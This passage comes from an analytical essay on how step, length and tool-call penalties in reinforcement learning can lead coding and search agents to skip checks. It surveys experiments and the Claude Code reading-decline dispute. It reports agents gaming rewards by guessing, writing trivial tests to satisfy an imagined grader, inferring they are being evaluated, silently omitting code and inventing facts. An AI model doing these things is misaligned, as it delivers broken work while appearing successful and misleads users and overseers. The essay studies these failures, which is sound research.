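| 0.01 | 3% | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 0.3% |

This can happen even when the charge accurately reflects the value of the agent's time. Suppose each extra step is as bad for the user as losing 0.01 of reward. A three-step check then adds up to 0.03, which is far less than the expected real loss of 1 but more than the expected training loss of 0.02. The developer could correct for this difference by dividing the charge by fifty, but that would be far too much for a spelling correction in a comment and far too little for an edit that could delete the customer database.

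The gap is widest when the scoring program doesn't test for the fault at all. If no scoring test exercises the second billing file, then $L$ is zero for that file in training. The break-even charge for reading it as a safeguard is then also zero, so any positive charge exceeds it.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) contrasts training environments that can be reset with the work of an agent that phones a bank about a billing dispute and can't undo the call. The paper adds that breaking a rule, such as skipping a required authentication step, often raises the measured success rate because shortcuts tend to settle cases faster.

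A similar problem arises when employers set pay. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides effort between work the employer can measure and work it can't. Strong incentives for the measured work draw effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect pupils' curiosity. A training reward similarly measures passed tests and steps taken but leaves out much of the harm that a check prevents.

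The comparison with workers fails in two ways. Workers dislike some kinds of effort and employers can't see all of it, whereas a developer has a full log of the agent's actions and chooses how much to penalize effort. The developer struggles instead to judge what each action was worth. The penalty is also more direct, because the agent loses reward every time it checks, whereas a teacher just earns nothing extra for encouraging curiosity.

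### Eight rollouts of the same task

The calculation so far uses average rewards, but GRPO compares rollouts within a group, which can discourage a check even when the charge is far below break-even.

Suppose that four of eight rollouts of the billing fix run a perfect three-step check and always succeed, while the other four skip it and each fail with probability 0.02. All eight then succeed with probability $0.98^4$, or about 92%. When they do, their rewards differ only by the charge for the extra steps, so the rollouts that skipped the check score higher.

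With a charge of 0.001 per step, each rollout that checks earns 0.003 less than each one that skips. If training only subtracts the group mean, the checkers' advantage is −0.0015 and the skippers' is +0.0015. These are small nudges, as the developer intended. In the other 8% of groups, at least one skipper fails and the checkers come out well ahead. Averaged over all groups, the checkers' advantage is

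$$\frac{0.02 - 3\lambda}{2}$$

which is positive whenever the charge is below 0.0067. Subtracting the mean alone therefore preserves the break-even charge.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the all-success group that is 0.0015, so the advantages become exactly −1 for the checkers and +1 for the skippers. A charge of 0.00001 would give the same advantages, because the difference in rewards and the standard deviation shrink together. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.94. When one skipper fails, the group's rewards vary much more, so dividing by their standard deviation gives the checkers an advantage of only about +0.38. Such groups are also much rarer, so they can't make up for the −1 that checkers get in the 92% of groups where every skipper succeeds.

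| Charge per step | Checkers' average advantage, mean subtracted only | Checkers' average advantage, also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +0.010 | −0.89 |
| 0.001 | +0.0085 | −0.89 |
| 0.0067 | 0 | −0.89 |
| 0.02 | −0.020 | −0.90 |

The two methods use different scales, so the signs of their results matter more than the sizes. With the division, a penalty two thousand times smaller discourages the check almost as strongly. If eight rollouts were split evenly between checking and not checking, the failure rate without the check would have to reach about 25% before training favored the check, however small the penalty.

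An uneven split makes the effect stronger for whichever behaviour is rare. If seven rollouts check, one skips the check and all eight succeed, the one that skips gets an advantage of +2.65, so a single lucky shortcut in an otherwise careful group is strongly reinforced. If seven skip and one checks, the one that checks gets −2.65, which makes it hard for checking to return once it has become rare.

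#### Why Cursor does not divide

Cursor says it left out the division when training Composer 2 because, when every rollout is equally correct, "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted". The length penalty in its reward, which follows a flattening curve, would be one source of such differences.

Other work describes the same effect. *APR* (2026) derives the cancellation for groups of correct answers that differ only in length, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that with two rollouts the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Li and Shi explain the underlying problem in terms of variance. If $O$ is the outcome reward and $\Phi$ is now a score for how the agent did the task, weighted by $\beta$, the variance of the total reward within a group is

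$$\text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

When every attempt in a group succeeds, $O$ doesn't vary, so only the middle term remains. Li and Shi treat this as an opportunity, because the agent can still learn from a penalty for clearly bad actions. But if the score is a step penalty, the agent learns only to take fewer steps from such a group.

The same problem arises in groups where every rollout fails, because the charge favours whichever rollout failed soonest, much as a high step penalty sends the grid-world agent to the nearest exit. In Li and Shi's experiments, training on a penalty with no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. Charging only successful rollouts removes this incentive to fail quickly, but it still penalises checks in groups where every rollout succeeds.

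*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation. With this constant, a low enough charge no longer discourages the check, but the charge would have to be impractically low. If the constant is 0.0001, the charge has to fall to about 0.000002 per step before the check in the example breaks even.

Another remedy is to drop groups from training when every attempt succeeds. The charge then counts only in the 8% of groups that contain a failure. If training subtracts the group mean from each reward without rescaling the result, the break-even charge rises from 0.0067 to about 0.086. This protects the check, but the charge no longer discourages waste on tasks the agent reliably solves.

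Some developers keep the division because, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* points out, removing it makes the training updates noisier. The effect on accuracy seems to vary. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares four variants of GRPO on school mathematics and finds that their average scores differ by at most 0.04. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports larger differences on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, for one of two models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 60% with the division and 85% without it, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored 86% with it and 84% without it. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they are weak evidence about checking.

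In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard GRPO and a penalty proportional to the length of a correct answer. Its accuracy on easy school problems fell from 81.2% to 76.1%, while its answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421. Training with a related method and no penalty raised accuracy to 85.1%. The difference was much smaller on the hardest contest problems, where accuracy was 23.3% with the penalty and 25.0% without it.

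The loss was larger on easy problems, as one would expect if all-success groups cause most of it. But the training set contained only contest problems, so the loss on school problems must have carried over from those. The run without a charge also computed advantages differently.

Peng and colleagues attribute part of the damage to wrong answers, which receive no length penalty and so distort the group average that correct answers are compared against. This distortion shifts every correct answer in a group by the same amount, so it can weaken the signal for being correct but doesn't change the gap between a correct answer that includes a check and one that leaves it out.

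### What the agent has to know about its own mistakes

To apply the break-even rule, an agent has to estimate the failure rate for the task in front of it. Suppose 95% of billing edits fail 0.5% of the time and the remaining 5% fail 30.5% of the time, for an overall rate of 2%. At a charge of 0.01, the three-step check is worth running only if the failure rate is at least 3%, so an agent that can't tell the edits apart does best by always skipping it. An agent that can identify the risky 5% checks only those, which is close to what a developer would want from a charge.

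Ding and colleagues tested whether models can make this kind of distinction. In the box game, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best policy in 23% of games when the prompt didn't give the probabilities for each box, and in 94% when it did. So the model could do the reasoning once it had the probabilities, but its own estimates were poor. On factual questions, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.618, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the researchers corrected the confidence scores with a separate statistical model.

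They also trained the model with GRPO on a coding task. The agent had to load a data file without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or whether to skip a header row. Each test revealed one of these facts, and each test or code run multiplied the final reward by a factor below one. The researchers varied the penalty for running code relative to the penalty for testing, so that guessing first was sometimes the better choice.

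Training cut the average number of tests from 2.67 per task to 2.13, but the agent still ran at least one test before its first attempt at the code on every task, whatever the charges. A charge therefore doesn't always remove checks, but this is a mild counterexample because the most likely value for each fact was right only about 67% of the time. All three guesses would be right on roughly 30% of tasks, so the first test was far more likely to be useful than one that guards against a fault that occurs 2% of the time.

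When the researchers also gave the agent estimated probabilities for each file, training produced a policy that did respond to the penalties. It ran fewer tests (1.98 per task) and earned a slightly higher reward (0.268 instead of 0.259), but its accuracy was slightly lower (99.1% instead of 99.7%).

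## Do agents trained with these charges check less?

Some agents do check less once the charge has a strong enough effect on them. The evidence is limited because most studies report only tool calls, turns and accuracy, and a drop in tool calls can mean less checking, less waste or both. Ding and colleagues did count tests and found the small drop described above, but on tasks where testing was clearly worth the charge. The best evidence on harder tasks comes from an agent whose only job is to check.

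### A model trained to break programs

Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model, to judge contest programs. It receives a problem and one program written to solve it. It can run Python and shell commands, but it can't see the official tests or a correct solution. When it rejects a program, it must also supply a short script that prints an input on which the program fails, and most of the reward for a rejection depends on that script working. A separate judge confirms that the input obeys the problem's rules and that the program fails on it. The main result is the share of faulty programs for which Arbiter produces such an input, so calling every program faulty doesn't improve the score.

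One of its successes depended on a late test. A program for a problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors had passed all the official tests. Arbiter spent three turns working out the program's method and repairing its own test script. In the fourth it ran 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answers, so it started looking for cases that would run slowly instead. In the fifth it found a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. It put all 200,000 cows into one group, and the program ran out of time.

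An agent that stopped after 2,000 tests without a failure would have approved a faulty program. In the rollout described earlier, Arbiter also built a worst-case input after its random tests found no errors, and that input revealed no fault. The random test results did not distinguish the two cases.

Deng and colleagues trained one version of Arbiter with a length penalty active at every training step. The penalty took 0.6 off the reward of any successful rollout that was longer than three quarters of the best-scoring rollouts in its group. When the median response had fallen from 25.9k tokens to 17.2k, Arbiter broke 62.3% of faulty programs and its mean reward was 0.777, both the highest of the run. As training continued, the median response fell to 12.9k tokens and the median number of turns dropped from 10 to 7, while the success rate fell to 59.1% and mean reward to 0.755.

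The first cut in length seems to have removed waste, since long rollouts had been running out of time and earning no reward. The rise in success doesn't prove that shorter responses helped, because Arbiter was also getting better at finding bugs during training.

The second cut is more troubling. Tokens fell by 25% and turns by 30%, so Arbiter wrote about as much per turn as before. It saved tokens by running something and reading the result fewer times. Timeouts can't explain the drop in success, because by then the system was aborting only 1.1% of rollouts.

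Still, this is a drop of 3.2 points in a single run. Deng and colleagues counted turns, not tests, and one turn can hold a single test or 100,000. They say only that the further shortening "coincides with weaker verification", and the evidence supports little more than that. They took the possible effect seriously enough to switch the charge on and off while training the final model.

### Fewer searches and fewer calculations

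Most other experiments with tools involve agents that look up facts or run calculations. Their tool calls are usually part of working out the answer, and only sometimes a check on it. Wang and colleagues, who penalize calls beyond the fewest that ever worked, give an example with both kinds of call. The question was whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. An agent trained without the penalty searched for Verdi, then for Thomas, and then for the original question, which was unnecessary because it already had what it needed. One agent trained with the penalty covered both composers in a single search, and another answered correctly from memory without searching.

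One correct answer can't show how often the model's memory is right, so it can't show whether that last saving was sensible. Results across whole sets of questions are more useful. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the charge using either GRPO or PPO, an older method that compares each attempt with a learned estimate instead of a group average. The uncharged agent, Search-R1, was also trained with PPO. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of searches in brackets.

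| Question set | No charge | Charge, with PPO | Charge, with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.9% (3.3) | 44.6% (1.0) | 44.4% (1.0) |
| TriviaQA | 59.6% (3.4) | 62.3% (1.1) | 59.7% (0.4) |
| PopQA | 42.0% (3.3) | 42.5% (1.1) | 43.1% (0.7) |
| HotpotQA | 38.0% (3.7) | 38.3% (1.5) | 36.6% (1.0) |
| 2Wiki | 32.6% (4.1) | 36.3% (1.9) | 31.1% (0.9) |
| Musique | 13.5% (4.3) | 15.2% (1.9) | 13.0% (1.2) |
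| Bamboogle | 37.5% (3.6) | 39.1% (1.8) | 25.0% (0.8) |

Most of the searches that the agents dropped were evidently unnecessary. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two datasets that supplied the training questions, agents trained with the penalty gave the same answer with fewer searches at least 80% of the time.

The questions in the last four rows combine several facts. On these, the PPO version still made between 1.5 and 1.9 searches and did slightly better than the uncharged agent. The GRPO version dropped to about one search and did worse on all four. This resembles the two stages of the Arbiter run, in which the first cut did no harm but the second did some. GRPO also led to fewer searches than PPO on every set, which fits the earlier calculation for groups in which every rollout succeeds.

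I would not lean on this pattern too hard.

Three of the four losses are 1.5 points or smaller, and the large one is on Bamboogle, a small set of questions. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the charged agents to search only when necessary, so part of the drop in searches may come from that instruction. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO, the charge cut its searches on Natural Questions from 1.7 to 1.0 and its accuracy from 40.3% to 35.5%. With GRPO, the model made just as few searches but scored 44.4%, so the training method mattered at least as much as the charge.

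The losses look larger when the tool runs code for contest mathematics. In preliminary results with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues' charge cut code runs from 2.0 to 0.6 per problem on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. On the 2025 contest, runs fell from 2.3 to 1.3 and accuracy from 23.3% to 17.5%.

Fang and Sun cite a loss of this kind as a reason for preferring their own method, *AdaTIR*. They report that *OTC*'s accuracy dropped 14.2% on the 2025 contest. That is a relative drop, from 23.3% to 20.0%, and amounts to one of the contest's 30 problems. It isn't clear that they reran *OTC*. They note that its code is not public, and they list it with a limit of three calls, while their own runs in the same table allow one. The figures probably come from Wang and colleagues.

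*AdaTIR* penalizes tool calls only when the answer is correct and the problem isn't too hard, and it limits how much the penalty can affect the advantage. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's code runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.83 per problem to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME, runs fell from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC23, an easier contest, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

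When Fang and Sun disabled the tool, the model trained with the charge still outscored the one trained without it by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME. It had apparently learned to do in text some of what it used to do in code. If so, many of the missing code runs were calculations it no longer needed the tool for. But Fang and Sun didn't separate runs that produced an answer from runs that verified one.

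They also tested the smaller model without the limit. Adding the charge directly to the reward cut code runs on the 2025 AIME from 0.97 to 0.27 per problem, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. With the limit, runs fell only to 0.70 and accuracy didn't change. The drop in accuracy is again only a couple of problems, and on the 2024 contest the model solved one more problem with the unlimited charge, so the fall in tool use is the firmer result.

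### When fewer calls came with better answers

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, used an *OTC*-style charge and got the opposite result. They trained models to decide whether the tables and figures in a scientific paper support a claim. Before deciding, the model can call tools that read out one row or column of a table, turn a chart into text, or enlarge part of a figure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the charge, and tested both versions on two sets of claims.

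| | Without the charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per claim | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Tokens per response | 2,760 | 1,362 |
| Accuracy on SciVer | 77.0% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on MuSciClaims | 73.5% | 78.6% |

This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because the rest of the reward was the same in both versions. Both included smaller penalties for very long responses and failed tool calls, so the experiment measures the effect of adding one charge to a reward that already had others.

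Fewer calls might not hurt here, because the model sees the original image whether or not it calls a tool. A coding agent that skips a file, by contrast, has no other view of it. Tools can also return misleading results, and an agent that makes fewer doubtful calls may have fewer of these to reason from. In the fully trained model, only about half of the calls on multi-panel figures ran successfully, compared with 97% on tables.

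The formula can also penalize a rollout for not using tools. If every correct rollout in a group used a tool, a rollout that used none gets a multiplier of zero. Such a rollout is almost always wrong anyway, so it usually loses only the credit for correct formatting, which is worth at most 0.1. This still slightly encourages tool use on the claims that needed it.

Zhou and colleagues did measure whether the model found the evidence that a claim depended on. The trained model found it for 90% of 300 claims, against 83% for the untrained model with the same tools. They didn't compare this rate with and without the charge, so their results don't show whether the missing calls would have been useful.

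Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether agents skip checks they need, because a charge could remove every useless call and a few vital ones without changing the average. *$R^2$* (2026) describes another agent that works with images, whose efficiency terms cut tool calls by 12% compared with plain GRPO, at almost the same accuracy (68.1% and 68.0%). It notes that a benchmark average mostly reflects the most common kinds of question, and so can't show where the differences arise. Its remedy is to report accuracy and calls separately according to how useful a tool is for each question.

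The clearest loss of accuracy was in a search agent. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult research questions in up to 48 turns each. Adding a length charge cut the average from 5.41 turns to 4.66 and the share of questions answered correctly from 29.5% to 22.6%, a loss of almost a quarter of the correct answers.

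The comparison method has no length charge. On questions the model already answers reliably, it trains the model to stay close to a slightly older version of itself, which wrote more briefly. On other questions, it leaves the ordinary training unchanged. One variant wrote shorter responses to easy questions than the charged agent did (2,147 tokens on average against 2,708), used 4.93 turns, and kept success at 29.6%. The main difference was on hard questions, where this variant still wrote 4,035 tokens and the charged agent wrote 3,426.

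The charge was supposed to be heavier on easy questions, but it seems to have taught the agent to be brief even on questions that needed more work. Wan and colleagues counted only turns and tokens, so we can't tell whether the lost turns would have confirmed an answer or found one. According to *CARE-PO*, other researchers have proposed rewards for individual calls to counter agents that cut calls indiscriminately.

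### Models that only write out their reasoning

A model without tools can still check its work by going back over a step. Arora and Zanette, whose length penalty compares each correct response with the others, counted how often a model backtracked on 500 mathematics problems. After training with the penalty, the average fell from 19.14 times per answer to 6.39.

The answers also got shorter, which could explain some or all of the two-thirds drop in backtracks. An answer a third as long would contain a third as many backtracks even if the model backtracked just as often per line.

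In early 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the same formula and measured how often the word "wait" appeared per token, which removes this problem. The rate still fell during training on mathematics. The longest correct answer to a question tended to have a higher rate than the shortest, so the penalty favoured answers that backtracked less. But on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the rate was about the same with and without the penalty, and among the shorter answers it was higher with the penalty. Length therefore accounts for some of Arora and Zanette's result but probably not all of it.

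Some backtracking is also wasteful. Wan and colleagues tracked a model's responses to 26 mathematics problems that it already solved reliably, while training it further without a length penalty. Words that express hesitation, verification or self-correction became more common, and so did repeated phrases, but accuracy on problems of this kind hardly changed. A penalty that removed those extra words would have reduced accuracy very little.

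Counts of words can't show whether the model stopped doing something it needed to do. Two further tests of the penalized Qwen3-4B come closer.

#### One spelling mistake in a long text

The researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors there were. Before training, it answered correctly in 94% of attempts by going through the text word by word. After 100 training steps with the penalty, it answered correctly in 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors.

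The model chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning. A penalty applied only to mathematics answers had therefore changed how it planned a very different task, much as the search agent's brevity spread from easy questions to hard ones. The model could still check carefully, since it returned to the word-by-word method when asked to work step by step.

The sample is small, at about 100 attempts per model, so a ten-point difference is roughly 2.3 standard errors. All the attempts also used the same text. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, not with a version trained on the same problems without a penalty, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the penalty and how much from the training.

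#### Missing methods in a refactored class

In the second test, the model had to turn one method of a class (a function that belongs to the class) into a standalone function, leave the rest of the class unchanged, and return the complete code. On two of these tasks, accuracy fell sharply in the most heavily penalized version of the model. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped, leaving out all the methods after it.

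None of the omitted methods needed a change. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need one, the model continued to the end of the class and its accuracy recovered completely. Its reasoning contained no sign of the omissions, and a second language model that read the reasoning couldn't detect them.

The researchers regard this as mild laziness because the model made every edit that mattered. That is fair if a person reads the answer and pastes in the new parts. But in an agent, the software around the model may write the returned class to disk, which deletes the omitted methods, and only a comparison with the original file or a test run would reveal the loss.

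#### Why the researchers were not very worried

Overall, they concluded that the penalty had no critically bad side effects. On 100 real chat requests, a judge model found that models trained with and without it differed little in problems such as confident errors and omitted information.

They also found an improvement in faithfulness, meaning how well a model's written reasoning reflects what its answer was based on. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When models switched to the hinted answer, those trained with the penalty more often wrote in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint. This held for three small models, and shorter responses accounted for only part of the improvement.

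Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite. They searched the reasoning for keywords, so a passage counted as faithful if it mentioned the hint, even to dismiss it. The later researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the hint, which is closer to the intended meaning of faithfulness.

The result is encouraging for monitoring models by reading their reasoning, but it has less bearing on whether they check. A model can admit relying on a hint without ever testing whether it is right, and the refactoring test shows that a penalized model can also take shortcuts without mentioning them.

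### Reads, tests and confirmations

None of these experiments compares how often a coding agent reads files or runs tests with and without a charge. Ruan and colleagues came close by training their software-repair agent both with and without the penalty on long turns, but they compared only the share of rollouts whose final code passed the required tests. Those tests cover existing features as well as the bug, so they would catch some of the damage from a skipped check, but they can't show whether the agent read or tested less. Cursor reports parallel tool calls in Composer 2, which could leave the number of reads unchanged or hide a drop in it.

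Counting an agent's checks is fairly easy. *CodeMidas* (2026) recorded how many different commands a coding agent ran to check its work after an edit during reinforcement learning. The average rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late in training. Among rollouts on the same task and at the same stage of training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks had a pass rate 4.2 percentage points higher. Some of that gap may exist because rollouts that are going well leave more room for testing. Comparing early and late training doesn't isolate the effect of a charge, but comparing the same counts from two runs that differed only in the charge would.

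Of the three kinds of check, only testing has fairly direct evidence so far, from Arbiter's lost turns and the tests that Ding and colleagues counted. The evidence on reading before a change is indirect, because it comes from agents that searched the web or examined figures and were not going to overwrite the material they left unread. These experiments provide no evidence on confirming before an action that is hard to undo, because none of them gave the agent such an action to take.

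## Do agents skip checks even when nothing is charged?

Agents can cut back on checks without any penalty, sometimes more sharply than with one. When Deng and colleagues applied their length penalty at every training step, Arbiter's median number of turns fell from 10 to 7. In a different run with no penalty, Arbiter's tool calls fell from an average of 4.9 per rollout to fewer than one. A developer who notices an agent checking less therefore can't assume that a penalty caused it.

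### When a guess is usually right

In the diagnostic run, which had no penalties, Arbiter was rewarded only for giving the right verdict on each program. It didn't have to supply an input on which a faulty program fails. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%, so it wasn't getting better at judging programs. The share of rollouts in which it used no tools rose from 45% to over 70%.

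The training set probably explains this, since 85% of its programs were faulty. An agent that labels every program faulty earns 0.85 on average without running anything.

Honest testing could earn less than guessing. On the harder part of the researchers' own benchmark, the untrained model with tools approved 61% of the correct programs and rejected about 67% of the faulty ones. At those rates, its verdicts would earn about 0.66 on the training set. It did better on the easier part, where the same calculation gives 0.87, about the same as guessing.

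Testing can lower the reward because most tests miss subtle bugs. Suppose one agent runs 2,000 random cases on a faulty program, finds nothing and approves it, while another rejects the program without running it. The first gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 1. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so training makes the first agent's tests less likely along with its wrong verdict.

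With an outcome reward alone, a check is worth only what it adds to the success rate. In the billing example, a perfect check raises that rate by only 0.02. If an unreliable test led the agent to break a working fix one time in fifty, that would cancel the gain. When every rollout in a group succeeds, training does nothing to preserve the check.

The reward may also have penalized extra tests indirectly. In Arbiter's main training, a rollout that ran out of tokens scored zero, and each extra test used up tokens. If the diagnostic run used the same rule, it still discouraged long rollouts to some extent. Guessing is the better explanation, though, because it also explains why the reward rose while accuracy didn't change.

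Under Deng and colleagues' full reward, guessing earns little. A correct "faulty" verdict earns only 0.05 by itself, so rejecting every program would average about 0.04. Approving every program would average 0.15. On the test benchmarks, the final Arbiter took 14 to 19 turns per program, one or two more than the same model before training. The length penalty had applied for part of its training. In these runs, checking seems to have depended more on how much reward guessing earned than on whether there was a penalty.

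#### Outcome rewards can push tool use either way

In other experiments, rewarding only correct answers has increased tool use. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool-call turns during such training, more than the paper's estimate of the most calls a correct answer could reasonably need. The reward included no penalty for tool calls, so it did not discourage the extra ones.

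*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports the opposite for models that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes and can choose whether to use visual tools. Tool use dropped to nearly zero as accuracy improved, even with training methods designed to counter length penalties. *ToolVision* (2026) also argues that outcome-only rewards suppress tool exploration.

Such a fall can be harmless. *Diversity Over Frequency* found that banning the tools made performance worse, and takes this as evidence that models learn from early tool use and later manage without it. This is plausible for a skill such as judging depth in a picture. It is much less plausible for the contents of a file that a colleague has just changed, because the agent can't learn the new contents from earlier practice.

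### Stopping at an imagined finish line

An agent can also run a test that gives it no useful information. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes a pattern seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. In its written reasoning, the agent considers which tests the evaluation will probably run. It then writes a couple of easy tests, passes them and declares the task finished, without covering the edge cases or meeting the real requirement.

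Fu distinguishes this from cheating because the agent doesn't alter the expected results or tamper with the reward. It does just enough to satisfy the grader it imagines. Fu attributes the habit to reward seeking, a term OpenAI and Apollo Research use for a model's tendency to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards.

One of Fu's examples comes from *MONA*, a Google DeepMind project. An agent writes a test to check that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The test passes, but the function is useless. The agent learned nothing from the test, because it could tell beforehand that the test would pass. A log of tool calls would still show a test after an edit.

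Agents can skip checks even without a penalty for steps, tokens or tool calls. If an agent thinks the evaluation will be shallow, it will expect no extra reward from further testing, and further changes might break something that already passes. A penalty would add another reason to stop.

Fu writes that the cause is still unclear, and some of the evidence Fu cites fits the explanation poorly. In an OpenAI experiment, training on capability alone made a model more likely to mention that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to fixing a bug. A model could still act on such a suspicion without writing it down.

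A case that Fu takes from Cursor shows that coding agents can at least infer that a task is probably an evaluation. An agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 and failed because its environment already contained the fix. It concluded that the task was probably an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of working one out. Trying to reproduce the bug was a sensible check, but the agent used the result to guess where the task came from.

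#### Anthropic's "laziness"

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) uses agentic "laziness" to mean giving up on a problem too early, giving partial answers or cutting corners. Skipping a check is one way of cutting corners.

The card discusses laziness alongside the context window, which is the amount of text a model can work with at once. Haiku 4.5's window was 200,000 tokens at release. As models became more capable, they reached this limit more often during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up near the limit and to keep working when far from it. Anthropic found this effective in combination with other measures, so the effect of the information alone is unknown.

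The remedy makes sense if the context window acts like the hard length limits described earlier. An agent that can't tell how much room remains risks running out with every extra check, even early in a job. Once it knows it has plenty of room, the same check carries almost no risk. On this reading, some skipped checks result from a penalty that nobody deliberately put in the reward.

### Claude Code in early 2026

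How often a model checks its work can also change after training. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one software task, a team of agents tested the finished program less often than a single agent running the same model.

A larger dispute concerned Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions over its recent performance, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), AMD director Stella Laurenzo filed a complaint in those words on April 2.

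In the GitHub complaint *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the user benvanik (2026) published an analysis, written by Claude itself, of 234,760 tool calls from one team's work on compilers and graphics drivers. The agent read 6.6 files per edit up to February 12, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

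The analysis gives an example of the damage. When the agent edited a file it hadn't read, it sometimes inserted new code between a comment and the function the comment described.

The agent also seemed to reason less. In the analysis, the estimated length of a typical block of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month, and to about 600 after March 12.

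#### Anthropic's explanation

In a postmortem published in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced users' complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were facing very long waits. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
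- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. It removed the instruction on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code and posts as bcherny, had already replied to the complaint on Hacker News. Cherny also pointed to an earlier change, saying that Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. Cherny dated the lower default effort to March 3, a day before the date given in the postmortem.

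Cherny also objected to part of the analysis. In March, Claude Code had started hiding the model's reasoning from users. Cherny wrote that this change didn't reduce the reasoning but did remove it from the stored transcripts, which may have misled Claude when it analysed them. The objection affects the estimates of reasoning length but not the data on file reads and edits, which are recorded separately.

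The weekly figures from the logs show how poorly the postmortem's dates fit the fall in reading.

| Week starting | File reads per edit | Change to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 launches with adaptive thinking (February 9) |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default (March 3 or 4) |
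| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug starts discarding reasoning (March 26) |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end (April 1) |

The three causes in Anthropic's postmortem don't fit the timing of the fall in reading. Reads per edit had almost halved by the week of February 16, about two weeks before the first change in the postmortem. The lower default effort could explain some of the later decline, but the bug appeared after the March period in which the ratio averaged 2.0, and the instruction about length was added two weeks after the logs ended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the reported symptoms align closely with the three causes, which may be true of users' complaints in general.

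Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. In a later comment, Cherny reviewed five sessions from another user, all set to high effort. The agent had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. The agent could have quickly looked up most facts of this kind, so it seems to have skipped both the reasoning and the check. But the user switched adaptive thinking off and soon reported similarly poor results.

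#### What the logs can't separate

The model also changed in February. Opus 4.6 may have read less because of how Anthropic trained it, regardless of its settings. Anthropic says it used training, among other tools, to make the next model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. But it doesn't say how, and Opus 4.7 came out after the logs ended.

The workload also changed. The team ran one to three sessions at a time in February and expanded to between five and ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Writing new code may need fewer reads per edit than repairing old code. The expansion came too late to explain the first drop, but it could have contributed to the later ones.

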